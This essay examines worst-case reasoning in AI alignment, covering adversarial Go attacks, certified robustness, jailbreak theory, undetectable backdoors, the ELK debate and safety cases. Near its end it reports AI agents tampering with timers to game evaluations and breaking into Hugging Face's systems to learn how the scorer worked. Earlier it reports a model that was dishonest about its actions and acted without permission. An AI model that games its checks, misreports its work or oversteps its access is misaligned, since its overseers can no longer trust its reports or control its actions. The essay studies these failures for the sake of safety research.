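The board game Go shows how much worse a system can do when somebody chooses the inputs. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of it, and the adversary won 97 per cent of its games, although it loses to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the whole ring.

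In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are already superhuman on average, and people can easily teach a beginner to defend against the ring attack.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training games, and the new versions never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. They also built a program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual kind was causing the vulnerability. They tested all three defences against newly trained attackers. The "visits" in the table measure how much the defender searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only about 64.

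| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
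| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers also took little compute to train. The new attacker that faced the nine-round defender used less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

The defences did help, since the fresh attacker won only 4 per cent of its games once the defender searched longer. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. In their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. They think that faster ways of finding attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents, might still produce a robust program. So the experiments show that three natural repairs were not enough, but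 they don't rule out a repair that would be.

The ring attack works on at least five other strong Go programs, and even the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the vision transformer, which it had never played. Different teams trained these programs in separate runs, yet the programs share a weakness that amateurs don't have. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, the usual training method, is the cause. If they are right, more runs of the same method would mostly repeat the mistake, so the failures of a training method may be far from independent.

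### What researchers can prove about a network

For certain image classifiers, a computer can go beyond searching for attacks and prove that no small change to a given picture will alter the answer. This is called certified robustness, and it is a worst-case guarantee over inputs because it covers every change up to a stated size.

The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The computer does this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for anything else, no permitted change can stop the network from answering "cat".

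The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how neurons' outputs are related. If two neurons both output a, the difference between them is always 0, but the method can only place it between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which usually makes the networks less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. If an attacker may change every value by up to 2 steps, the best method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) provably classifies 65 per cent of the test pictures correctly, half a percentage point more than the best earlier method in the comparison. It gets 79 per cent right on unaltered pictures, whereas ordinary networks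 get well over 95 per cent. With changes of up to 8 steps, the highest proved figure in the comparison is 40 per cent, achieved by SortNet, a method from 2022. At that size, the leading methods limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art".

Proved accuracy is much higher on simpler pictures. For handwritten digits, it is 94 per cent even when every pixel may change by up to 30 per cent of the range from black to white.

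Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the answer. In the basic version with two possible answers, if a share p of the noisy copies gives the winning answer, no change smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the vote. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 93.3 per cent, the radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

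The radius measures the total change to the picture, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), the new method certifies 44 per cent of pictures in CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 33 per cent in ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at a radius of 1.5. Both radii are too small to cover the single white pixel. These figures are better than those of the other methods in that comparison, but they are not an upper limit. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, did better on ImageNet than its own method, although they took 9 to 12 times as long to run.

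So trained systems can meet a worst-case standard over inputs, but so far only for small changes and for some of the pictures. A picture can fail the check even if no attack exists, because the computer may be unable to rule one out. The percentages are averages over a test set, so the guarantee is worst-case only for small changes to each certified picture, not across pictures.

Certification also partly avoids the worst case over models, because the proof is about the finished network and the owners needn't know what else training might have produced. If training goes badly, fewer pictures pass the check, and the owners can see this before they use the network. But this works only for a property they can write down exactly, such as "the answer stays the same", and they have no formula for "the model doesn't deceive us".

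### Language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made adversarial machine learning more difficult. Progress had been slow even on small changes to images, where researchers agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as success. An attacker of a language model can write almost any text, and no measure of distance separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who asks and why, so two judges may disagree about whether an attack has worked.

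Robustness is also harder to measure in language models. An attacker can change each colour value in a picture slightly, in whichever direction increases the model's error, but words don't vary smoothly. An automatic attack on a language model may therefore fail because the attack is weak, even when a patient human would succeed. Many of the most important models are also commercial products that their owners can change at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might produce little progress. Their argument means that claims of robustness are often too vague to check, though it doesn't show that language models can't be robust.

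Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove a limit on what training can rule out. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with the bad part having weight α. The text that the model has already read changes the balance between them, by Bayes' rule:

new odds of the bad part = α / (1 − α) × (probability of the text under the bad part / its probability under the good part)

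Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. Six sentences make the two parts equally likely, and eight make the bad part about 99 per cent likely. If further training reduces α to one in a billion, the model is a thousand times safer at the start of a conversation, but a prompt needs only three more sentences to have the same effect. The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. According to the theorem, training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves some prompt that brings the behaviour back.

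The result assumes that the network behaves like such a mixture, that the bad part keeps behaving badly as the prompt goes on, and that each added sentence helps, on average, to tell the two parts apart. Nobody has shown that real networks always satisfy these conditions. The theorem doesn't apply when α is zero, and a limit on the length of the prompt can keep the bad part unlikely. It also covers only the model, not a separate filter that checks the answers. When its assumptions hold, however, it is a good reason not to treat a low average rate of bad behaviour as a worst-case result.

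### Flaws that nobody can detect

A different limit applies to inspecting the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company wants to plant a backdoor that lets a customer who knows a secret get approved by changing a few details of an application.

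In one construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the application. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid. Somebody who can only submit applications and see the decisions can't find one that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, so the guarantee protects the attacker. But anyone who could read the code would see the backdoor, because the check is an extra component.

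The other construction applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns. The company draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Even an inspector who sees every number in the network and all the training data has no efficient way to tell that anything is wrong. This proof also depends on the unproved assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

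Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make two models that look alike to every efficient inspector, although one is robust and the other is so fragile that a small change to any input can alter its answer. No efficient procedure can certify the robust model by examining it, because the same procedure would also pass the fragile one. Networks that already have a valid certificate are unaffected, since a correct proof rules out any backdoor that works through changes of the size it covers. Builders should therefore train a network to be easy to certify rather than train it first and hope it can be certified.

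The theorem also assumes a dishonest trainer with a secret key, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden flaws. An undetectable flaw may still be removable. In the second construction, the bank could draw the random numbers itself and retrain the last layer without learning whether the old network had a backdoor. But ARC's breaker is allowed to suppose that training has produced a model with a hidden trigger, much like the signed order in the discussion of relaxed adversarial training, and the builder can't reply that a careful enough inspection is bound to find the trigger.

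### Excluding only the clear catastrophes

Defenders of the worst-case standard can reply that it isn't meant to cover most of these failures. Since 2018, Christiano has wanted to rule out only failures in which a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. KataGo is still playing to win when it loses its ring of stones, but it misjudges the position. The injury classifier let the exploding eyes through because it misread the sentence.

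Ziegler made the same point about his own experiment. The classifier could fail by accident, because even a system that was "trying its best" would fail whenever it missed an injury. The catastrophes he feared most, such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false information, take a lot of skill. An AI with that much skill should also be able to refrain. In his words, such systems "just need to not do it", and he considered this one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

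Ziegler suggested changing the experiment to match. Only vivid descriptions of an injury would count as failures, and the researchers would train the story-writing model itself instead of a filter. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write a vivid description except by chance. Any model that did fail would understand enough about injuries to learn to avoid them. He called this speculation. When a reader asked why the project had stopped, he said that such changes would basically mean starting over and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks.

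I find the reply convincing about mistakes, but it covers only an AI's own conduct. If the AI's makers also rely on a filter to catch dangerous actions, the filter's accidental misses matter again. The reply also assumes that training can give the AI the right aims. One reader asked Ziegler what "the right incentives" would be, but no answer appears on the page.

The second point became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These failures were more common than in the previous model. They are much less serious than the disasters Ziegler had in mind, but they occurred without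 any far-fetched scenario, so the model did poorly by an average-case standard too. OpenAI's decision shows that testing can catch such a model, and that greater ability doesn't automatically make good conduct easier to train.

### What developers have to show instead

Since nobody can certify a frontier model against every catastrophe, governments and companies increasingly ask for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls a system "safe enough" if it does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a safety case can succeed even when someone can still describe a way the system could fail.

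*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer may argue that the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the AI could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the argument might rest on the advice of other AIs that have earned trust. An argument from weakness comes closest to a worst-case standard because it holds regardless of the model's goals, but it stops working as models become more capable.

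The phrase "a given context" makes a big difference. Long (2026), who studies among safety engineers at the University of York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that these engineers normally state the conditions under which a system will operate and leave out contrived situations it was not designed for. They also usually consider intended use rather than attacks. The maker of a lift, for example, has to show that it is safe up to its rated load. By that approach, KataGo might pass for use against ordinary opponents. Long doubts that the approach transfers easily to highly capable AI, and thinks that applying it there raises the scientific questions that agent-foundations researchers study. A general-purpose assistant has no obvious rated load, and some of its users will deliberately look for contrived situations.

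OpenAI extended the idea to training in September 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents, and admits that it is hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

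The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the guidelines in more detail. OpenAI advises developers to clean their training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and to stop training if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. Automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to disguise it. OpenAI also recommends isolated computers, records that nobody can alter, and a live monitor that pauses a run before a misbehaving model does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

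These measures handle the worst case over models differently from ARC. The builder in the ELK game has to find a training method that never produces a bad model, whereas OpenAI accepts that a run may produce one and tries to limit what it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's aims. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

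Several layers of protection are better than one, but they may fail together. If three layers each miss one harmful action in 100, and the misses are independent, only one harmful action in a million gets past all three. But if one in 1,000 gets past all of them for the same reason, such as a shared software flaw, the true rate is about a thousand times higher. The misses are especially likely to coincide if the model itself is searching for a way through. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the layers perform together, and that evidence has the usual limits of testing. A monitor that has caught all of 3,000 staged incidents probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 incidents of the same kind, but real incidents may be different.

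Mowshowitz was not sure OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but he thought following them fully would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out its view of the most urgent practices in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and dangers now appeared earlier, while developers were still building a system. The institute hopes its work will inform later technical standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements. For now, OpenAI largely decides how strong its own safety cases have to be, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

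## Does worst-case reasoning mislead research on trained systems?

Unlike OpenAI's guidelines, which start from what developers can test and monitor during a training run, the builder–breaker game starts from what might go wrong in a model nobody has trained. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks this can lead research badly astray. Commenting on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he complained that the game encourages people to take one speculative danger after another for granted, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

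Suppose a breaker raises five dangers against a simple training method, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of being real. A researcher who designs around all five is preparing for a case with about a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring. A method that handled this case would also work in easier ones, which is why Christiano accepts the extra difficulty. But such a method may not exist, or may be very strange, and meanwhile nobody has checked whether the first danger is real.

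### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner's example is an AI meant to seek out diamonds. Developers first train a network to predict data and imitate people. They then switch to reinforcement learning and reward the network for approaching a diamond but not other objects. The breaker objects that the AI could learn to seek the reward itself, which is called wireheading, because such an AI would do just as well in training as one that seeks diamonds.

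Turner conjectured that when the rewards begin, the network will know about training processes in general but won't model its own in any detail. If it already has a concept of a diamond, the first updates may connect its decisions to that concept. After that, training has little left to correct, so a circuit that models the reward process gets hardly any reinforcement. In a simple case, the network chooses between two objects and earns a reward of 1 for the right one. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that it chooses correctly. This falls from 0.25 when p is 50 per cent to about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, so most of the updates go to whatever the network learned first.

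Turner granted that this argument might fail, but he objected to how people respond. In his experience, they conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work and devise complicated schemes in which modelling the feedback gives the AI no advantage. He preferred to ask which training settings cause an AI to model its feedback, and he sketched an experiment. Researchers could take a network trained by imitation, use interpretability tools to find the concepts that drive its decisions, and see which of them reinforcement learning connects to the reward. If developers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, he would add up the current probabilities. But while there was time to learn more, he saw no reason to treat the present uncertainty as fixed.

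Demski replied that the game allows all of this. The builder can give Turner's argument, and if the breaker's objection rests on something an experiment could check, the builder can respond by running the experiment. He compared the game to searching a tree of possibilities, in which the searcher can return to a branch that looked bad at first if the others turn out worse. In his view, people who treat every counterexample as decisive and never go back are playing badly. Turner largely accepted this and said he was criticising the game as he imperfectly remembered people, including himself, playing it.

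But Demski also admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he didn't see how to extend their results with high confidence to much more capable systems. He compared this extrapolation to judging the land beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. He suspected that Turner saw humans, present networks and future AIs as parts of one fairly uniform region of possible minds. Demski was unwilling to assume that, and thought AI safety needed very rigorous arguments because humanity might get only one chance.

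Demski and Turner also disagreed about large networks. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a big network with random parameters already contains small subnetworks that could learn the task well on their own. Demski argued that a large enough network would therefore contain, from the start, a subnetwork that seeks reward as well as one that seeks diamonds, and training would need some reason to favour the second. Turner expected simplicity to be that reason. Early training builds on simple features, such as edge detectors, and he thought these would be steering later training before the network modelled its own training. He also objected that if Demski's argument worked, no loss function would be safe, because one can imagine a reward-seeking subnetwork whatever the developers reward.

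Demski saw this as the crux, because he would consider the problem of deceptive AI basically solved if somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process. Program length may not be such a measure, since the shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well contain a model of the universe. He knew of no measure that did better, although people had tried to find one. He hoped instead for loss functions that depend on the network's internal computations, as the ELK builder's penalties do.

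Turner didn't need the AI to want only diamonds. He thought an agent could have several values, and would tend to choose plans that served several of them. Demski pointed out that this depends on how the agent combines its values. Suppose two plans score 2 and 1 on one value, and 1 and 2 on another. If the agent maximises a weighted average, with weights of 49 and 51 per cent, the plans score 1.49 and 1.51, and it always picks the second. If it bargains between the two values instead, it settles on an even split between the plans, which scores 1.5 on each value. Demski wasn't persuaded that reinforcement learning would produce agents that bargain by default.

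Experiments could settle much of the argument about early training, where Turner's conjecture is most specific. They would provide less evidence about whether the concept of a diamond continues to guide the AI's decisions later. Turner acknowledged that the AI would eventually model its makers and its training, and might then deceive its makers.

### Does the AI's judge have to be flawless?

In late 2022, Turner came to reject the demand that an AI never be able to fool whatever judges its plans, a demand that makes many alignment schemes difficult. His post *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

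To explain the difficulty, he imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the two versions behave alike, but the second has a reason to look for mistakes in her judgement. If she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans that involve the teacher a little too highly, the second boy starts spending time near the gym. A far cleverer boy might discover a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that gets a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

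The danger grows with the number of plans the AI considers. Suppose one plan in a million fools the judge completely. An AI that picks the best-scoring of a thousand random plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking one that does. With ten million plans, it will almost certainly pick one.

Turner would rather have an AI that values diamonds directly. If it can think about its own thinking, it will avoid plans that might trick it into believing it has made diamonds, because those plans produce fewer diamonds. It may still make mistakes, but it isn't searching for them. Its values don't have to be perfect either, just as someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" still likes candy.

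The SmartVault is the kind of AI Turner was warning about. It searches for actions whose predicted video gets the best score, so it also searches for errors in the judgement of the people who score the videos. Christiano likes to work on such simplified cases, but Turner thought that a simplification could remove the solution. To simplify the problem of a diamond-seeking AI, people had imagined an AI that considers every possible plan and never reflects on its own thinking. If a sensible agent needs reflection to avoid plans that would fool it, the simplified problem may be impossible even though the real one isn't.

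This is a good reason not to study only that sort of planner. It is a weaker objection to ARC, which expects strong incentives to build such planners if they work well. Turner's alternative also starts from an AI that already values diamonds, but the breaker asked how training would produce one and how anybody would know. A critic of his posts pointed out that either design can fail if it is imperfect enough, because an AI that seeks good evaluations would then manipulate its judges, and an AI with the wrong values would fight us for resources.

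### Settling for less risk

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader case in 2022 against demanding airtight solutions. They said many researchers imagine a superintelligence and ask how to prove it completely safe. Since nobody knows what kind of system that will be, these researchers get very little feedback on whether they are making progress. They may also end up trying to add safety to a finished system, when most decisions that determine its safety come early in development. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to ask whether a measure improves the current situation. Information security professionals usually do this, trying to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

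They thought it highly valuable to raise safety from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If a system faces 1,000 independent dangers, for example, this raises its chance of surviving them all from 37 to 90 per cent. They answered people who say humanity has only one chance by arguing that, although extinction either happens or doesn't, its probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and researchers can reduce it.

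Hendrycks and Woodside also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence will exploit every flaw that exists. That assumption treats the defence as a fixed set of rules, like a tax code in which clever companies find loopholes. A judge who asks whether somebody acted reasonably is harder to get around, and other AI systems could act as such judges. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that this defence would fail if one AI were far more intelligent than all the others, or if the AIs colluded. So their argument doesn't rule out the breaker's worst case, but it identifies conditions that people could try to prevent.

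They wanted the field to spread its efforts over several lines of research, as investors do. A commenter replied that investors diversify to reduce the variation in their returns, while people trying to prevent extinction should care only about how far they lower its probability. The commenter still agreed that variety was probably worthwhile, because it helps researchers learn which approaches work.

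Most of this applies better to a search for proofs about an imagined superintelligence than to Christiano, who never wanted theory to replace applied research. But the game does count partial solutions as failures. A penalty that produced an honest reporter in 90 out of 100 training runs would lose the round, just like one that never worked. That rule is sensible for someone looking for a method that always works, but it would be a bad one for a company deciding which safeguards to add next month or a funder allocating the whole field's budget.

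One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, who had written a doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, thought that they usually make a problem much harder, so people should be careful where they use them. The commenter expected that no available technique could make a language model fully robust, even against a fairly restricted attacker. But they were still excited about Redwood's attempt to build a perfect injury filter, because people learn interesting things by trying.

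### Can researchers read out what a model knows?

ELK is a concrete case for Turner and Demski's dispute. Many of the breaker's stories assume that a human simulator is much simpler than a direct translator, and researchers can now look inside language models for signs of either.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without telling their method which statements were true. They used a probe, a simple formula that reads the activity inside a network and turns it into a probability. The probe sees each question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". If it gives these the probabilities p₁ and p₂, its loss is

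(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, because the term would then be 0.25. Burns and colleagues found probes of this kind that matched the true answers fairly well. But they could check the probes only on questions whose answers people already knew, and on those questions an honest reporter and a human simulator agree.

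Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a character in the text would say "yes", a probe that gives probabilities of 1 and 0 for one group and 0 and 1 for the other also has a loss of exactly zero. In tests on real models, when they added a character's opinion to film reviews, the method often found that opinion instead of whether the review was favourable. This was closer to a human simulator than to an honest reporter, though the opinion was written in the text, so the model didn't have to work it out.

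Here the breaker's reasoning helped research on trained systems. The counterexample came from looking at the loss alone, and the researchers used it to choose which experiment to run. They couldn't have learned from it how often real probes would go wrong.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve kinds of question, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 25 + 31 = 66.

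They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's own output coincide, so a probe could have learned to detect either. On Bob's they differ. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as

share recovered = (probe's score − Bob's score) / (Alice's score − Bob's score)

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, Alice scored 0.87 and Bob 0.53. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of that gap, for a score of about 0.79. It recovered 89 per cent when trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on all of Bob's. So the probes mostly distinguished true statements from false ones even when the model's output was false. They worked best in the middle layers of the network.

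Burns and colleagues' method did less well. It recovered 54 per cent when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when fitted to all the questions, which is closer to how they meant it to be used. The best probe's results also varied a lot by topic, from 92 per cent on one set of questions to 40 per cent on a set about science.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a basic form of the anomaly detection that ARC had proposed. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question fell from the usual pattern. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, the detector rated Bob's as more unusual 95 per cent of the time, although it was built without any examples of false answers. In practice, it would be difficult to set the threshold for an anomaly, because honest answers to hard questions may look unusual too.

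Models trained to misreport are imperfect evidence about ELK. Their training taught them Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's mistakes, so keeping the truth available helped each model do well in training. Training usually made only a small change to a network that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Bob's mistakes follow short rules that people wrote, whereas a human simulator would have to model how people interpret what they see. People also know the answers to all the questions, but the breaker's hardest case is a model that has learned things no human knows, and whose training never rewarded representing them in human terms. The experiment shows that the truth can be easy to find in a model that gives a different answer, but not that it will stay easy to find.

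In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a test that more closely resembles the SmartVault. A model learns to predict several measurements meant to show whether an event has happened. Researchers can train their detection methods only on cases where the measurements are trustworthy, and must then distinguish cases where the event really happened from cases where all the measurements were tampered with. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did not detect tampering perfectly. Mallen and colleagues point out that these models, unlike the quirky models, were not trained on the true outcome. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the model had not learned to tell real events from tampering, rather than because the method failed to extract what the model had learned.

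A theorem now supports the breaker's first counterexample. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the AI nor its developers can observe the sunshine directly, so the developers' feedback can't depend directly on it. Suppose the developers judge from the temperature whether it was sunny, and happen to be right on every training day. As with the SmartVault's two reporters, the rewards then can't distinguish an AI that reports what it believes about the sunshine from one that reports what the developers would conclude.

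Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect. They represent an AI's beliefs as a diagram of causes and effects, which gives ELK a formal definition but leaves open how to find such a diagram inside a real network. The theorem covers strategies that don't favour any of the equally capable AIs they could produce. It doesn't establish how often training would produce a dishonest one, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network or favour simpler models. Turner's conjecture about diamonds depends on a preference between equally capable AIs, so the theorem is consistent with both that conjecture and Demski's doubts.

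*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that depends on how models generalise. During training, developers vary the quality of the evaluator and tell the model how good it is. After training, they ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge it, hoping that it will then report what it knows. The paper cites encouraging earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that larger models do this better. A breaker would say that the model may have learned only to satisfy the best evaluator it met in training. But researchers can test this by using weak evaluators on questions whose answers the researchers know, which is the kind of check Turner had asked for.

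### Have the breaker's stories come true?

Outside such experiments, models have learned to game their evaluations without anybody intending it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes cheated on programming tasks. For instance, a model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. Cheating was far more common on some sets of tasks than on others. In a June 2026 post, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also gamed its evaluation, and METR did not consider its figures for the model's abilities robust.

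The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious. The agents' task was to do well on what the evaluation measured, but METR concluded in its August report that they seemed to have broken into another organisation's systems mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The SmartVault's AI does something similar when it tampers with the camera.

This incident shows that trained models can reason about how people score them and act on that reasoning, which makes one of the dangers Turner raised much less speculative. But his conjecture about diamonds concerned the first stages of reinforcement learning, so an incident involving finished agents doesn't test it. An AI's interest in the scorer during an evaluation also doesn't show that it wants high scores for their own sake.

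The incidents also differ from the ELK report's central story, in which a model has detected a theft but its reporter says that all is well. When METR asked a model in 2025 whether its cheating was what the user wanted, the model generally answered no. That answer is consistent with honest reporting, but a human simulator would have given it too, because people could see the cheating for themselves. The breaker's story is about events that no human can detect, so if one had happened, there might be no incident report.

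A single well-documented case shows that a failure can occur, but showing that it is typical requires knowing how often it happens. Published incidents can't be used to estimate that rate, because people write up the runs that go wrong. Even a rare failure can matter when agents carry out millions of tasks.

ARC and Demski both made clear that the failures described in the builder–breaker game were meant only as possibilities. Demski added that he would worry about AIs manipulating their feedback even if nobody had ever seen it happen. The observed cases support the claim that such failures can occur, but the method didn't depend on those cases, and they can't justify treating its stories as forecasts.

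An example from software security helps distinguish these claims. If a programmer says she is 99.99999 per cent sure her code has no serious flaw, a critic can name a hypothetical flaw to show that nobody should be so sure, even if he doesn't believe the code has that particular flaw. But if he wants her to spend a month repairing it, she can fairly ask him to demonstrate it first.

Researchers sometimes go beyond saying that a plan has no guarantee and call it doomed. Demski wrote that a plan that relied on AIs seizing their reward signal would be about as doomed as one that relied on their not doing so. Turner asked, "Are the failures equiprobable?" The answer doesn't affect a worst-case judgment, since neither plan comes with a guarantee, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing which plan to work on. To find out, that person would have to run a test outside the game's hypothetical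 scenario.
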